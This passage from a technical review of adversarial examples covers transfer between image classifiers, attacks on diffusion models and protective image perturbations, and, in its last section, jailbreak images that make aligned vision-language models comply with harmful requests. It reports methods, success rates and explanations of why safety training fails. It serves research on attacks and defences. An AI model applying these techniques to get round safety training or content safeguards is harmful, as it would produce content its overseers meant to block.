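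"Universal adversarial perturbations" tests perturbations that are each a single pattern that can be added to any photograph. One was made for each of six networks, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs and changing each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels. On the networks they were made for, the perturbations changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs. They also transferred to the networks they were not made for, where they changed 39% to 74% of the labels. In a separate test that limited the L2 norm instead, a universal perturbation changed CaffeNet's label for 85% of images, while random noise of the same L2 norm did so for 10%.

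The comparison with noise suggests that boundaries near different photographs face in related directions. To check this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images. Each of these perturbations points straight at the nearest boundary. They identified the 100 main directions among the perturbations, and a random combination of those directions changed the labels of 38% of new photographs, nearly four times the rate for ordinary noise. The network is therefore vulnerable in similar directions around many images, and transfer to other networks suggests that those networks share some of these directions.

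### Shared patterns in the data

Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that networks trained on similar photographs learn some of the same non-robust features. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this account, since they did not transfer and new networks trained on them learned nothing useful.

Tramèr and colleagues provided more direct evidence by making a perturbation without a surrogate model. They computed the difference between the average three and the average seven in MNIST, then used it to move each digit towards the other class by an L2 distance of 4. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for the linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, but only from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

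The perturbation came entirely from the data, so no property of a surrogate can explain these errors. The experiment shows that patterns in the data can make attacks transfer. But these patterns were at least partly visible, unlike those in the wrong-label experiment, because some of the altered pictures contained a faint "ghost" of the other digit.

### Overlapping directions of attack

Tramèr and colleagues also asked how many independent directions an attacker can use. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss and $\epsilon$ the L2 budget. If the loss is nearly linear, the most an attacker can add to it is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, by moving along the gradient. If a smaller increase of $\gamma$ is enough to change the label, any direction works as long as its cosine with the gradient is at least

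$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\|g\|_2}.$$

The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ of those directions can each produce at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the maximum increase. If a fifth of the maximum increase is enough, the attacker has up to 25 such directions.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" tested whether perturbations that fool one network (the surrogate) also fool another (the target). For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, it found an average of 44 perpendicular directions in which a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 5 fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. For two convolutional networks, it found only 15 directions, of which about two transferred.

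Tramèr and colleagues suggest that larger adversarial subspaces (sets of directions that work as attacks) are more likely to overlap, but size alone cannot explain the overlap they measured. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, and two randomly placed 44-dimensional subspaces of that 784-dimensional space would have no direction in common. Something in the data or the models must therefore cause the overlap.

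The measurements explain why larger perturbations transfer more often. In the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was about 1.64 from the digits on average, and the boundaries of two ordinary networks were only 0.32 apart. A perturbation of length 5 goes far enough past the first boundary to cross the second. Training the target with the form of adversarial training then in use widened the gap to only 0.63, so attacks still transferred.

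### Aligned gradients and smooth surrogates

The same linear approximation shows how much a transferred attack should raise the target's loss. If the attacker moves a distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta,$$

where $g$ is now the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive two conditions for transfer from this formula: the target must be sensitive to small changes, and its gradient must point in a similar direction to the surrogate's. They add that the surrogate's loss should not depend much on which examples it happened to train on. A surrogate with an irregular loss can lead the attacker to a weak spot that another model lacks.

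They tested these ideas on eights and nines from MNIST, training surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits. For each learning method, they compared a strongly regularised model with a weakly regularised one. The strongly regularised models had smaller gradients and were harder to attack directly, but they made better surrogates. Attacks remained almost as effective when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. Attacks also tended to transfer better when the surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's. The main results held for Android malware detectors, so they are not specific to images, but all the models were small by current standards.

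Liu and colleagues' results on ImageNet seem to conflict with this account, because the gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular, yet untargeted attacks transferred well. But a cosine close to zero can still matter in so many dimensions. For an image with 150,528 values, the cosine between a random direction and a gradient is typically about 0.0026, so a cosine of 0.05 would make a transferred attack about 19 times as effective as noise of the same length. Large attacks with many steps also move well away from the original image, so the gradients at the original image explain only part of their effect.

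In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that adversarial examples transfer better when they are made on adversarially trained models. This agrees with the results for strongly regularised models. It also fits the account based on data, since adversarial training removes patterns that only some networks use and may leave those that most networks share.

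The three explanations are compatible. Shared patterns in the data could make gradients align, and aligned gradients would produce overlapping directions of attack. Alignment and overlap therefore partly describe transfer, and still need a cause. The surrogate's smoothness instead affects how well the attacker's search finds weaknesses that the models share.

### A link with transfer learning

Networks that share fragile patterns might also share useful ones. In transfer learning, an engineer adapts a network trained for one task to another, often by keeping its internal features and training only a new last layer. *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under smoothness assumptions, transfer learning works better when attacks transfer well between the original network and one trained directly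 on the new task. Both kinds of transfer depend on how closely a linear transformation of one network's output can match the other's.

One study measured the effect of a transferred attack as a share of the effect of an attack built directly on the target. In one experiment, five networks were trained on CIFAR-10, adapted to STL-10, a similar collection of photographs, and then tested against attacks built on a ResNet18 trained on STL-10. The share was 0.54 and 0.61 for the two ResNets of the five, which reached about 77% accuracy on STL-10. It was between 0.32 and 0.35 for the other three, whose accuracy ranged from 28% to 55%.

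Among those three, the share did not rise with accuracy. The ResNets may also have scored highly because the attacks came from another ResNet. The experiment supports a link between the two kinds of transfer but does not show that attacks reliably predict how well a network will adapt.

### Recent measurements

*NAT* (2025) tested a new attack on far more networks than earlier studies, which had used fewer than five targets. With VGG16 as the surrogate and one try per image, it reports average success rates of 84.0% on 16 convolutional networks and 25.0% on 7 transformers. The best earlier methods in the comparison reached 71.5% and 18.9%. Attacks built on a convolutional network therefore do transfer to transformers, but much less often than to convolutional networks.

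Transformers are not generally harder to attack by transfer. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured cross-model success rates of 91.1% to 93.4% for vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% for convolutional networks. The lower rate on transformers in *NAT* is probably due more to the difference between surrogate and target than to any special resistance in transformers.

There is less evidence on how well attacks transfer between networks trained with different objectives. Awad and colleagues compared ordinary with adversarial training, but both teach a network to predict class labels. Their results do not show how well attacks would transfer from such a classifier to a network trained on captions, such as CLIP.

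Many published rates also overstate transfer at small budgets. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, warn that the lack of a standard test may have biased comparisons, and propose a common benchmark. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines the usual test, an untargeted attack with a max-norm budget of 16/255. A change that large can cause errors by degrading the picture. With a budget of 4/255, the best attack succeeded 14.3% of the time on average. Targeted attacks reached at most 11.7% at 16/255, and almost none transferred at 4/255.

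These results suggest that networks' shared weaknesses are harder to exploit with small changes than the high transfer rates imply. They do not undermine the basic finding, because older experiments with noise baselines showed that image degradation alone does not explain transfer.

### Shared data or shared architecture

Transfer shows that two networks share a weakness, but most tests cannot show where it came from. ImageNet classifiers usually share their training photographs, their labels and much of their training method, and many share a basic design. Separate training sets do not solve this if they come from the same collection. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of MNIST threes and sevens. The models learn similar weights, so they have similar adversarial examples.

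The drop from 84% to 25% in *NAT* may reflect training method as well as architecture, because some of its transformers, such as BeiT, differed in both. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that similar architecture is not enough for transfer when one model is much more robust than the other.

Liang and colleagues ran a better test, which varied the training data and kept the architecture fixed. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 subsets with different proportions of animals and vehicles, built attacks on these networks, and applied the attacks to a ResNet18 trained only on STL-10 vehicles. As the training sets became more similar, the transferred attack's share of the full effect rose only from 0.31 to 0.36. A second measure, of whether the two networks' outputs changed in related ways, rose from 0.15 to 0.36.

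Data made a modest difference in this experiment, and attacks from even the least similar network had some effect. This may be because the networks share a design, or because animals and vehicles have edges and textures in common. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, by contrast, changing only the correlations in the data took transfer from rare to almost complete.

The causes can also interact. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell threes from sevens, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that their signs were opposite in threes and the same in sevens. The product of the two pixels now predicted the label perfectly, but only the quadratic model could compute it. The usual attack still easily fooled the linear model, and changing whether the two pixels' signs matched easily fooled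 the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. The models' designs determined which patterns they could use in the same training data.

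## Tests on models that generate images

The networks in the transfer tests all assign a label from a fixed list. An image generator has no such list, so it has no decision boundary for an attacker to cross. If small perturbations also cause errors in generators, explanations based on boundaries are incomplete. A classifier built from a generator might resist such perturbations, since it has to model what each class looks like and not only what separates one class from another.

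### Early attacks on autoencoders

An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent vector, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, imagine two people who save bandwidth by sending each other only latent vectors. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, altered so that the receiver's decoder produces something else, such as a request for money.

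Their most effective attack takes a source image $x$ and a target image $x_t$ and searches for an altered image $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|x - x^*\|_2 + \|f_{\text{enc}}(x^*) - f_{\text{enc}}(x_t)\|_2,$$

where $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder and $\lambda$ sets how much the size of the change matters. On MNIST, an automatic check found that the decoder rebuilt every attacked four as a zero. Random noise of similar size hardly affected the rebuilt digits. The perturbations were large, however, with an average L2 norm of 2.96, or about 27 of the 256 brightness levels per pixel.

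Kos and colleagues also trained a classifier on the latent vectors and attacked that instead. When the target was a four, the classifier labelled every altered digit a four, but the decoder rebuilt none of them as a four. The attack on the latent vector produced fours in 76% to 98% of cases, depending on the original digit. To fool the classifier, the attacker only has to push the vector across a boundary, and the vector may still be far from any that the decoder would turn into a four.

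An untargeted attack is hard even to define for a generator, because a generator has no label to change. Kos and colleagues tried to move the latent vector as far as possible from its original position, but the attack usually failed because that distance can always grow. The survey *Adversarial Examples* reports that Tabacof and colleagues found autoencoders much harder to attack than classifiers.

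### How a diffusion model edits an image

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ to give

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as the noise level $t$ rises. A network called the denoiser learns to predict $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps. To edit one, a common method (SDEdit) adds a moderate amount of noise to the picture and then removes it, usually guided by a text description.

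A pixel-space model works directly on pixel values. A latent diffusion model, such as the widely used Stable Diffusion, compresses the image with an encoder, adds and removes noise in the latent vector, then decodes the result. This saves computation but puts an encoder between the picture and the denoiser, much as a VLM puts one between the picture and the language model.

### Perturbations meant to protect images

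Several tools use attacks on diffusion models to protect pictures from unwanted editing or imitation. The owner of a picture adds a small perturbation before publishing it, so that a model produces poor results from it. *CAT* (2025) credits PhotoGuard with introducing the idea. One version of PhotoGuard looks for a perturbation within the budget that minimises

$$\|E(x+\delta) - E(y)\|_2^2,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $y$ is an unrelated target image. Glaze, which protects artists' styles, also attacks the encoder. AdvDM instead maximises the denoiser's error, and Mist combines the two aims.

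The owner is at a disadvantage because the perturbation is fixed once someone downloads the picture, while an imitator can choose the model and the processing later. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledges that the protection may not withstand future methods and that imitators can use an artist's older, unprotected work.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on work by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated images for ten text prompts. Five crowd workers compared each image with one from a model trained on the unprotected pictures, judging quality and style separately. The success rate is the share of workers who preferred the imitation made from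 protected work. A rate of 50% means the protection made no visible difference, while an effective protection should bring it close to zero.

The most effective way to remove the protection was to add random noise to the pictures and then run an off-the-shelf upscaling model on them. The median success rate was above 40% against every tool. The method worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), so it did not depend on the image generator having already learned the style. Even without removing the protection, the success rate against Glaze was 30%, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the training script.

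The crowd workers may have missed flaws that artists would notice, and protection varied a lot between artists. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, designed to resist these methods, but it cannot protect pictures that artists have already published with earlier versions. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) compares a new, faster tool with nine others and reports that noisy upscaling still removes most of the protection from all of them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another method, LightShed, which estimates the perturbation and subtracts it.

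### Where the weakness lies

Nearly all of these attacks had targeted latent diffusion models. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, tested whether pixel-space models are vulnerable too. With full access to the model, they used PGD to maximise the denoiser's error on each image, then edited the attacked images with SDEdit. The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the edited images with those of a reference collection. Higher values mean worse images. The reference collection differs between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

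| Model | Works on | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | latent vectors | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent vectors | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent vectors | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

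FID slightly overstates the robustness of the pixel-space models, but the gap between them and the latent-space models is still large. At 16/255, a measure of perceptual difference from the original picture rose from 0.21 to 0.26 for Guided Diffusion and from 0.22 to 0.68 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The models differ in more than whether they have an encoder. The second stage of DeepFloyd IF uses a low-resolution copy of the picture as a guide, which Xue and Chen did not attack. The fairest comparison is between DiT and Guided Diffusion, which were both trained on ImageNet, but even these have different architectures.

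Stronger evidence comes from attacks on different parts of the same model. An earlier paper by Xue, Chen and two others, *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023), concludes that attacks on latent diffusion actually target the encoder and that the denoiser is robust. The survey *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (2024) reports that representation-space attacks on the latent vector fail even with a larger budget. In small experiments, *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) also found that attacks became much weaker when they could not use the encoder's gradient.

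Xue and Chen offer two reasons. The encoder can magnify a perturbation, changing the latent vector by up to ten times as much as the pixels, and the denoiser has learned to cope with random noise at many levels. Training on noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Sutton and colleagues found that training classifiers with large random noise did little to protect them. A denoiser also has to predict a value for every pixel, which constrains it much more tightly than a single label constrains a classifier. This may matter more than the noise, but no experiment has separated their effects.

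If these perturbations don't affect pixel-space models, those models should also be able to remove them. Xue and Chen tested this on pictures protected with AdvDM at 16/255. Cleaning the pictures with a pixel-space model lowered the FID of later edits from 297 to 161, close to the 166 for unprotected pictures. With a latent model the FID was 300, which they attribute to attacks transferring well between latent models. Latent models can sometimes work, though, since Hönig and colleagues weakened the protections with Stable Diffusion XL, which is also a latent model.

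In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) report an effective attack on SDEdit with pixel-space models. Their attack disrupts the denoiser's internal features instead of maximising its prediction error. A further step makes the altered images look natural, and because this is their aim, their perturbations may exceed the per-pixel budgets that Xue and Chen used. The result still undermines the claim that pixel-space diffusion cannot be attacked, which the failure of other known attacks does not prove. The evidence that the encoder is the easier target stands.

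### Classifying with Bayes' rule

A conventional classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier learns how probable the image is for each label and then applies Bayes' rule. If all classes are equally common,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)}{\sum_c p(x \mid c)}.$$

A diffusion model cannot easily compute $p(x \mid y)$, but its prediction error provides an estimate:

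$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\Big[w_t\,\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \varepsilon\|_2^2\Big] + C.$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser's noise prediction given class $y$, $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level, and $C$ is a small constant that the method omits. The classifier adds noise to the image, measures how well the model predicts that noise under each label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. With two classes and weighted errors of 40 for "cat" and 43 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is about 95%.

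In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested this method on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They also tried adjusting each image before classification, by up to 8/255 per pixel over five steps, to make it more probable under the diffusion model regardless of class.

| Method | Unaltered images | Max norm 8/255 | L2 norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, an older generative classifier | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% |
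| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Adjustment, then a conventional classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Adjustment, then the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Adversarial training with synthetic images | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |

The main result of 75.67% is higher than the RobustBench record of 73.71%, but it was measured on only 512 images, so its standard error is about 1.9 points. Most of that accuracy also comes from the adjustment. Under the max-norm attack, Bayes' rule alone gave 35.94%, and replacing the diffusion classifier with a conventional one after the adjustment lowered accuracy by only four points. Two other generative classifiers in the study scored zero under attack, so modelling the images is not enough to make a classifier robust.

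Chen and colleagues also showed that an ideal diffusion model would have 100% robust accuracy. In their analysis, the ideal model fits both the training and test images, and it labels an input by its closeness to those images. An attacked photograph is still very close to its original, so the result follows almost directly from these assumptions. It does not show that a model able to generalise to new photographs would be robust.

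One attraction of the method is that it is not tailored to a particular kind of attack. Under StAdv, which distorts shapes slightly instead of perturbing pixel values, the adversarially trained network in the table scored 2.93% and the plain diffusion classifier 93.55%. But the diffusion classifier scored the same on unaltered images, so the attack may simply not have worked against it.

### How stronger attacks changed the results

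The adjustment step resembles DiffPure, an earlier defence introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to a conventional classifier. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was originally measured at about 71%. To compute the exact gradient, an attacker has to backpropagate through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. The gradient also changes with the random noise.

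Chen and colleagues computed the exact gradient, averaged it over several draws of the noise, and reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53%. *DiffAttack* (2023) independently reduced that accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with similarly averaged gradients was stronger than AutoAttack against purification defences, so a good AutoAttack score is weak evidence that such a defence is robust.

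Randomness seems to account for much of the robustness that remains. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random choices as well as the weights, and concluded that these defences work mainly by evading the attacker's search, not by removing adversarial perturbations. This is compatible with the ease with which diffusion models remove protective perturbations, because an artist fixes the perturbation without knowing how an imitator will process it, whereas an attacker with white-box access can design one to survive a known purifier. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that purification also neutralises attacks on an ImageNet classifier, but its attack ignores the purifier and therefore resembles the artist's situation.

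Attacks outside the usual budget do still more damage. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard purification defences on CIFAR-10 against DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, and both had 0.0% robust accuracy. The paper's new defence was substantially more robust, but defences of this kind have often looked strong until someone designed an attack for them.

Chen and colleagues' own defence has been tested less thoroughly than DiffPure. Their main attack ignored the adjustment step when computing the gradient. They could compute the exact gradient only for a version with one adjustment step, where using it reduced robust accuracy from 69.92% to 69.53%. This suggests that the approximation is good for one step, but it may be worse for five. RobustBench would exclude the defence because it runs an optimisation loop before classifying an image, and the 75.67% figure still seems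 to be based on Chen and colleagues' own attacks.

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports 79.52% accuracy under AutoAttack for a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2.0. This is surprising because the encoder is the easiest part of a latent model to attack. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) instead aims to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the classifier's answer, a guarantee that would not depend on the strength of any attack.

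More recent work mostly uses diffusion models to help train conventional classifiers. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) builds classifiers on a diffusion model's internal features and claims good robustness without adversarial training at that stage. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) instead combines such features with synthetic images during adversarial training. The resulting classifier doesn't need to run a diffusion model for every image it labels.

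### Which explanations need a decision boundary

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues also applies to an encoder, because an encoder adds up weighted contributions from thousands of pixel values and the argument does not require a decision boundary. The steady rise in Stable Diffusion's FID with the perturbation budget is consistent with this. Superposition could also contribute, because the encoder has to represent a picture with fewer numbers than the picture has pixel values, but these experiments do not measure overlap between features.

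Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold model describe where a decision boundary lies, and the concentration-of-measure proofs concern distances to an error or a different label, so none of them applies directly to a model that edits images. Part of the dimpled manifold account might still apply in another form, since an encoder could also respond too strongly to changes that move an image off the manifold.

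The theory of non-robust features needs a new definition of usefulness for generators, because Ilyas and colleagues define it by correlation with a label. For a generator, a pattern could instead be useful for rebuilding an image or predicting noise. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such patterns differ from the ones classifiers use, since diffusion models learned little from the non-robust features of supervised networks.

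A classifier that applies Bayes' rule to a generative model has a decision boundary wherever two classes fit an image equally well, so the explanations for ordinary classifiers apply fully to it. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a perfect generative model would yield the most accurate classifier possible, but that classifier would still be fragile. A better model of photographs would therefore make classification robust only if the evidence for the right class does not depend on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

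## Jailbreak images tested on models whose weights are known

A VLM, like a latent diffusion model, has an image encoder that may be vulnerable to small perturbations, but a jailbreak image must also overcome the language model's safety training. In 2023, several groups made images that did this on open VLMs, to which they had white-box access.

### Images that worked where text attacks failed

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compares attacks on text with attacks on images. The text attacks used two existing methods that search for a string of up to 30 tokens (words or parts of words) that makes a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. The better method succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older language model without safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned to avoid harmful output.

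These failures did not show that Vicuna was robust, because text attacks can fail even when a working input exists. Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2 for which a brute-force search had already found an input that worked. The better text attack solved only 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens.

The image attack succeeded every time on all four open VLM variants tested. The average L2 change ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image measures 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.86 is just over half a brightness level per value. (The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but its own distances differ by a factor of about three to four and a half.)

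Carlini and colleagues' success rate of 100% is based on a lenient test, which counted an attack as successful if the chosen toxic word appeared anywhere in the answer. In a few of the text experiments, the answer contained the word followed by a disavowal. They also give examples of attacked VLMs complying with requests that the models otherwise refused, but no measured rate for this.

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) measured compliance directly. They optimised a single image to make 66 hateful sentences more probable as outputs, then paired it with 40 harmful requests, most of which had little to do with those sentences. People judged ten answers to each request. The table shows how often MiniGPT-4, a VLM built on Vicuna, complied.

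| Input | Hateful content | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Attacked image, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Attacked image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Attacked text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The image made the model comply with more requests for help with violence and disinformation, although the 66 sentences covered neither, so it seems to have changed how the model responded in general. But with the unaltered image, MiniGPT-4 complied with about half the requests in those two categories, so its safeguards were already weak.

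A LLaVA model built on LLaMA-2-Chat was harder to attack because LLaMA-2-Chat had received more extensive safety training. Qi and colleagues tested it with 1,225 text prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, and rated the answers with an automatic classifier. The strongest attack raised the share of toxic answers from 9.2% to 52.3%.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) attacked a similar LLaVA model. They tested whether an image could make the model comply with harmful requests, with people judging compliance on 100 requests not used to build the image. They also tested whether an image could make the model ignore an ordinary request and produce an exact sentence the attacker had chosen.

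| Largest change per pixel value | Complied with harmful request | Produced the exact sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 76% | 94% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 99% |
| 32/255 | 90% | 100% |
| No limit | 64% | 100% |
| Text attack instead of an image | 82% | 13.5% |

Both attacks needed a budget of more than 2/255. A budget of 2/255 allows an L2 change of about 3, over three times what Carlini and colleagues needed on their version of LLaVA. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. Carlini and colleagues aimed for a few toxic words in a single conversation, whereas each of Bailey and colleagues' images had to work across many requests.

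Text attacks improved quickly. The newer method that Bailey and colleagues used, shown in the last row, reached 82% on harmful requests. This result supports Carlini and colleagues' conjecture that better text attacks would also break aligned models. Much of the early gap between images and text therefore came from weak text attacks. Images still gave far more precise control when the goal was to make the model produce an exact sentence.

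### What these attacks share with attacks on classifiers

An image attack on a VLM works much like an attack on a classifier. Every step from the pixels to the probability of the next word is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can compute how a small change to each pixel value affects the answer. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of replacing one word with another. Qi and colleagues found that their text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and still did worse at making the 66 sentences probable, even when they limited the change in each pixel value to 16/255 and put no limit on the text.

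Qi and colleagues also point to the size of the input. There are about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible images of 224 by 224 pixels. MiniGPT-4 converts each image into 32 vectors, which take up the same space as 32 tokens of text, and 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only $10^{128}$ combinations. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, since the language model receives only the 32 vectors. A more important advantage is that the attacker can add up small effects from 150,528 pixel values, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. Qi and colleagues note that images may not always be easier to attack, because better search methods for text could close the gap.

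The third shared property is that training did not cover these inputs. Ordinary classifiers never train on attacked photographs. Vicuna had learned to refuse harmful requests in text, and MiniGPT-4's developers connected an image encoder to it without changing Vicuna's weights. That process did not teach Vicuna how to respond to unusual vectors from the encoder.

The vectors that a language model receives from an image need not resemble those of any text. Bailey and colleagues report that they could not bring an image's vectors close enough to those of a written instruction to affect the model's behaviour, but that they could control the model by optimising the image for its effect on the output. A jailbreak image therefore probably does not work by imitating a written instruction. It may give the language model vectors that no sentence could produce, which safety training on text would not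 have covered.

### Why safety training can be overridden

The properties shared with classifiers don't explain why a model stops refusing requests it was trained to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that most attacks on neural networks cause mistakes, whereas a jailbreak gets the model to do something it can do but has been trained not to do. They propose two ways in which safety training fails.

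The first is competing objectives, where the model has learned aims that can conflict. Pretraining teaches it to continue text plausibly, instruction training teaches it to do as the user asks, and safety training teaches it to refuse certain requests. An attacker can write a request so that refusing it would go against what the model learned in pretraining and instruction training.

The second, mismatched generalisation, occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. Pretraining uses such varied text that a large model may learn to decode an unusual encoding that rarely appears in the examples used to teach refusal. The model can then decode a harmful request in that encoding but does not refuse it.

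Wei and colleagues tested the proposal by designing text attacks based on each principle and trying them on three leading models of the time, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and 317 others that they had not seen while designing the attacks. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests from the safety tests and on more than 96% of the requests overall.

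The researchers also ran controls. One family of attacks gets the model to begin its answer with words that a refusal would not naturally follow. When the researchers replaced that opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 no longer produced the harmful content. In another family, reversing the instructions eliminated the effect for every request in the set. The attacks therefore depended on their wording, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts, and did not succeed merely because the requests were longer or stranger.

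The evidence for mismatched generalisation is less direct. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety training data, so Wei and colleagues could only infer that the data lacked the encodings used in their attacks. Later papers mostly adopt the two explanations without establishing whether they are correct. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) extends both to multimodal models by argument alone, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis about failures that are still not well understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to confirm mismatched generalisation by combining text attacks that a model resists when each is used alone.

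Both explanations seem to apply to jailbreak images. Mismatched generalisation fits the images' unusual vectors well, since the language model can still answer fluently when given them but fails to refuse as it learned to. Competing objectives help explain why the attacker needs to control only the start of the answer. Carlini and colleagues found that once a model had begun with harmful text, it kept producing more without further help. In ordinary writing, a refusal seldom follows a compliant opening, so a model that has learned to continue text plausibly will tend to keep complying.

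Refusal appears to depend heavily on the first few words of the model's response, but controlling them does not guarantee a harmful answer. When Bailey and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, compliance fell from 92% to 64%. They examined the failures and concluded that the image had become too specialised, making the model give the expected opening without answering the request.

The image experiments do not separate the two explanations, because Carlini, Qi, Bailey and their colleagues attacked existing models without changing their safety training. A better test would add attacked images to the safety training of one copy of a model and compare that copy with another trained on the same amount of extra text. If mismatched generalisation is the main cause, the first copy should refuse more often, including under attacks that differ from those in its training.

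### Requests written in the picture

Some attacks put a harmful request in the image as readable text. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) cites an average attack success rate of 82.5% on six open VLMs for one such method, FigStep. It also cites success rates for HADES of 90.3% on a later version of LLaVA and 71.6% on Google's Gemini Pro Vision. HADES combines readable text with generated harmful pictures and an adversarial perturbation, so its results cannot show how much the text contributes.

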